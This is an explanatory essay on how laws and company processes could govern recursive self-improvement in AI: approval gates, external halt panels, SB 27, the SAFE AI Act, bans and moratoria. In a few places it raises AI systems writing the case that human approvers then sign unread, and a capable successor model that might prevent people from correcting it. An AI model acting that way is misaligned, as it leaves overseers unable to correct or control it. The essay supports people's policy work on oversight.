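*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) goes further and says who should make each decision. Before a research project starts, human researchers would sort the AI's expected actions by risk. Routine work could then go ahead at full speed, while anything harder to reverse would need a written case and a person's approval. The paper's examples are changes to the process that trains the next model and to the evaluations used to judge it. These change the learning rules and the acceptance test, so the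 proposal puts human effort where one edit can do the most damage.

Creating or promoting a successor would always need human approval, however routine the work behind it. Ginns and colleagues want a person at every boundary between generations to act as a brake. Another reason to require approval at this point is that a new model makes earlier safety checks out of date, so any approval given to its predecessor should not carry over.

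A halt would be easy to start, but only a person on an external review panel could lift it, and nobody inside the company could overrule the panel. The panel would report to a government body and could do so without going through the company's board. This power would sit outside the company because a manager who could restart a training run would be under great pressure to do so. If a billion-dollar run takes 100 days, each idle day costs about $10 million, and a false alarm would cost just as much per day. The panel would need enough qualified people to respond at any hour, and governments would probably have to require companies to accept it.

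Ginns and colleagues applied their structure to five imagined incidents, each based on something AI systems have done in experiments. The structure would have stopped three of them before they took effect.

If an engineer approves AI-written training code without reading it, the log records a human sign-off even though nobody has exercised any judgment. A written case for the change helps a little, because an auditor can later compare it with the code, but an AI may have written the case too. A company could test its approvers by occasionally slipping in a change with a known fault, much as airports test X-ray screeners by adding images of fake weapons to their scans. If an engineer approves eight out of ten faulty changes, that engineer's sign-off is little assurance that a change is sound. Such tests would make "meaningful approval" measurable, at least for the kinds of fault somebody has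 thought to plant.

### Writing a law that recognises self-improvement

A law has to distinguish a dangerous loop from ordinary work. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) launched an initiative on RSI in August 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, and Jackson is working on the initiative's risk thresholds. IST defines RSI as a process in which a system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it "meaningfully more capable", and then uses the improved version to improve further.

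The word "meaningfully" is difficult to apply. Few people would call a 1 per cent improvement to a system meaningful, but a hundred such improvements in a row make it about 2.7 times as good ($1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$), and a company could make them one at a time without crossing any threshold. A threshold should therefore apply to the total change since a fixed date.

**Limits on growth.** The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would directly regulate the pace of AI progress. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced it in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Act would empower CAISI, a federal centre for AI standards, to make companies set and keep to limits on "the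 rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A bound on capability growth would apply to every form of self-improvement, but someone has to measure the growth. If the legal limit were twice the earlier pace, regulators would face the same difficulty as with Anthropic's own acceleration threshold, where METR's measurement was too imprecise to show when the company had crossed it. Regulators would also have to decide whether gains from a scaffold count as growth in the model's capabilities. An evolved scaffold roughly tripled the share of coding tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved, although the model's weights never changed. A bound on inputs such as computing power would be much easier to check but would miss this sort of gain.

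Another strength of the SAFE draft is that government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. A rival bill, the MONITOR Act, would instead require developers to get approval before releasing a model, which may be too late if the model is already working on its successor. The SAFE draft's main weakness is delay. Hashim and colleagues note that emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. A company with six-month rounds could produce three generations of models in that time.

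**Limits on computing power and timing.** California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, contains two limits that regulators could enforce without measuring capability. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. From April 2027, such a developer could devote only a set percentage of its computing power to that R&D. It would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a model's weights before using the model to automate R&D. While waiting, it could test the model and sell access to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the bill could also bring speed limits and even absolute limits on capability, which would require someone to measure capability. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and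 have advised one of its co-sponsors.

The waiting period would affect the form of self-improvement as well as its speed. During the wait, a company could still use its previous model and improve the scaffold around it, and scaffold changes are the form of self-improvement that people can read most easily. Retraining would restart the wait, so a loop that retrained its model every day could never use the new models for research. Companies would therefore have a reason to combine changes into fewer, larger updates, and each new model would differ more from the last. Reviewers would have more time for each update but also more to review.

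How much the computing cap would slow progress depends on where the legislature sets it. Suppose the cap halved the computing power a company uses for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress on software would fall by about 27 per cent if research labour stayed the same ($0.5^{0.45} \approx 0.73$). But the cap also covers the chips that run AI agents, so research labour would probably fall too. If both halved, progress would halve. And because the limit is a percentage, a company could return to its earlier level of R&D computing by doubling its total computing power.

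**Bans.** Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence. If a law banned only superintelligence, a company could legally run every round of the loop except the last, and in a fast loop nobody may recognise the last round in time. To address this, the bill also prohibits systems with certain "precursor" traits, so it would apply earlier but to more systems. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that it would cover existing ones. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for a vote on Sanders's bill or two other AI bills.

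Reason also reported that Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the bill in the House, wants a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Read literally, such a ban would cover a university group running the Darwin Gödel Machine for two weeks in a sandbox. An exemption for small projects would solve that problem, but deciding what counts as small would again require measuring spending, computing power or capability.

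The engineer who approves training code unread is a useful test of all these rules.

| Rule or definition | Does it cover the unread approval? |
|---|---|
| The scientists' 2024 red line | Unclear, because the engineer has approved the code but not assisted |
| Ginns and colleagues' definition of RSI | No, because it requires that no person be involved, though their proposed structure would demand a written case |
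| Institute for Security and Technology's definition | Yes, if the code makes the system meaningfully better and the new version continues the work |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Only if CAISI defines "meaningful human oversight" strictly enough |
| SB 27 | Its limits on computing power and time apply whether or not anyone read the code |
| Ban on superintelligence | Only if the resulting system is superintelligent or has a listed trait |
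| Ban on RSI | Depends on whether AI still "builds" a system when a person signs off |

Rules that refer to human involvement are the easiest to satisfy by having someone sign off without reviewing the work. SB 27 is harder to evade this way, but it would slow a careful company as much as a careless one.

Existing law may also reach some of these cases without defining RSI. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) applies the *Caremark* doctrine, under which company directors have a duty to oversee serious risks. The essay argues that a self-improving system becomes ungovernable through design choices, such as turning off permanent logs to save time or letting a model deploy its own code without a second approval. A logistics firm with a route-planning agent that rewrites itself might be a clearer test case than a leading laboratory. But directors owe this duty to the company,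 so it protects the public only where the public's interests coincide with the company's.

### What if a rival doesn't slow down?

The main objection to all these restrictions is that a developer who accepts them may lose to one who doesn't. This objection is weak for slow loops and strong for fast ones. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a rival that works at the same pace but skips the two-week review after each round. If rounds take six months, the rival needs about three and a half years to catch up. If rounds take a week, it needs about 20 weeks.

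A careful company that holds back risks more than profit, because it may make the world less safe if a less careful company takes the lead. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* accepts this point and suggests that companies commit to a speed limit, with an exception if keeping to it would put them behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The exception makes sense for one company, but if two companies each consider the other less cautious, neither has to slow down, so an outsider would have to judge which one is. Forethought also wants a responsible third party to sign off on any decision to improve capabilities rapidly, partly so that companies can reassure one another.

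A joint slowdown would remove the disadvantage if every company could check that the others were complying. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down on those terms. The essay Keep the Future Human argues that rivals will trust the limits only if they are hard and unambiguous. It proposes capping the computation that goes into a neural network, because computing power is much easier to control than software. The cap should work best for large training runs. It would do little about an agent that edits its scaffold on chips the company already owns, and inspectors would have to work inside the company to notice such an agent. A fixed cap also weakens over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, after two years a company under the cap could train a model that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start.

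Regulation can achieve something similar without an agreement between companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with little setup time, although preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. Such a rule would deal with competition inside the country but would not bind foreign developers, so the same objection would apply between countries. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for urgent international agreement on RSI for similar reasons.

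The remaining reply is that keeping loops overseeable may slow them only a little. This looks right for some measures. In the Hyperagents experiment, keeping the rule for choosing parents under human control did not measurably reduce performance, and a two-week review adds only 8 per cent to a six-month round. Nobody has shown the same for the more ambitious proposals. Weston and Foerster's claim that co-improvement is faster would be the most useful to test, for example by giving teams of people and AI the same research problem and budget as autonomous agents. If the mixed teams did better, companies would need no law to keep people in the loop, at least until the agents improved.

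### Waiting for better standards, or stopping

Some people who take RSI seriously think governments should not set standards for it yet. One sceptic is Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. His *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, came out a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said its staff had used early versions of that model to improve the training of later ones.

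Good evidence supports this scepticism. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) examined a proposed framework for regulating frontier AI and found that its most important requirements depended on methods nobody has developed yet. These included metrics for RSI and a system of certified assessors, which the institute expects to take years to build. Even so, the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

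A standard can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's findings on how training affects models' control of their written reasoning reversed between March and November 2026. If a regulator had based a monitoring standard on the March result, companies would have built their compliance systems around a weakening safeguard and could have cited the standard as proof that they were safe.

But this argument is stronger against some standards than others. Nobody knows how much capability growth is too much, so a legal limit set today would be close to a guess. Regulators could, however, already require permanent logs, an acceptance test that the system can't edit, and a second approval for changes to training, because these are ordinary engineering practice and need no new metric.

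People who favour a moratorium can accept nearly everything the sceptics say about measurement. They conclude that nobody should run a loop without being able to tell whether it is under control. Successors can inherit a fault before anyone notices it, and a sufficiently capable successor might prevent people from correcting it, so trial and error could fail where it matters most. They also think a halt would be simpler to enforce than detailed rules. In one version, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to existing AI. Members would track chips to check that others were complying.

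Support for some restriction has grown quickly. In September, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect and two other organisations issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged governments to limit RSI. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asked for immediate limits in response to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier AI. In December, a California legislator went further and introduced SB 11, which would impose a moratorium.

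Ginns and colleagues object on practical grounds. They argue that a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agrees to it and others can verify compliance. They see no sign of such an agreement, so they want to prepare for RSI instead. A moratorium's supporters could answer that few companies have enough chips to matter, and that a halt by the leaders would provide more time even if others kept going. How much time depends on how far behind the others are.

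A halt would also delay medical and scientific benefits, and some of the safety research that AI can now help with. Chips would continue to accumulate unless the agreement limited their production, so progress could be abrupt when the halt ended. The agreement would need a condition for ending the halt. If that condition is safety, judging whether it has been met requires the same metrics whose absence makes standards difficult. Without them, a temporary halt might become permanent or end whenever political support ran out.

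The choice between waiting and stopping depends heavily on how soon RSI might arrive. If it is ten years away, regulators can spend several years developing good metrics. Mowshowitz thinks it could well be less than a year away, in which case those metrics would come too late. He endorses SB 27 for that reason, and says that a year earlier he would have worried too much that a bill like it would be too aggressive or badly implemented. His estimate is uncertain, but a mistaken waiting period is fairly easy to fix, because a legislature can shorten or repeal it and the company still has its models. If regulators instead let a loop run that nobody can stop, that mistake may be impossible to fix. This favours starting with limits that are simple to check and easy to lift, with an expiry date so that lawmakers have to review the evidence.
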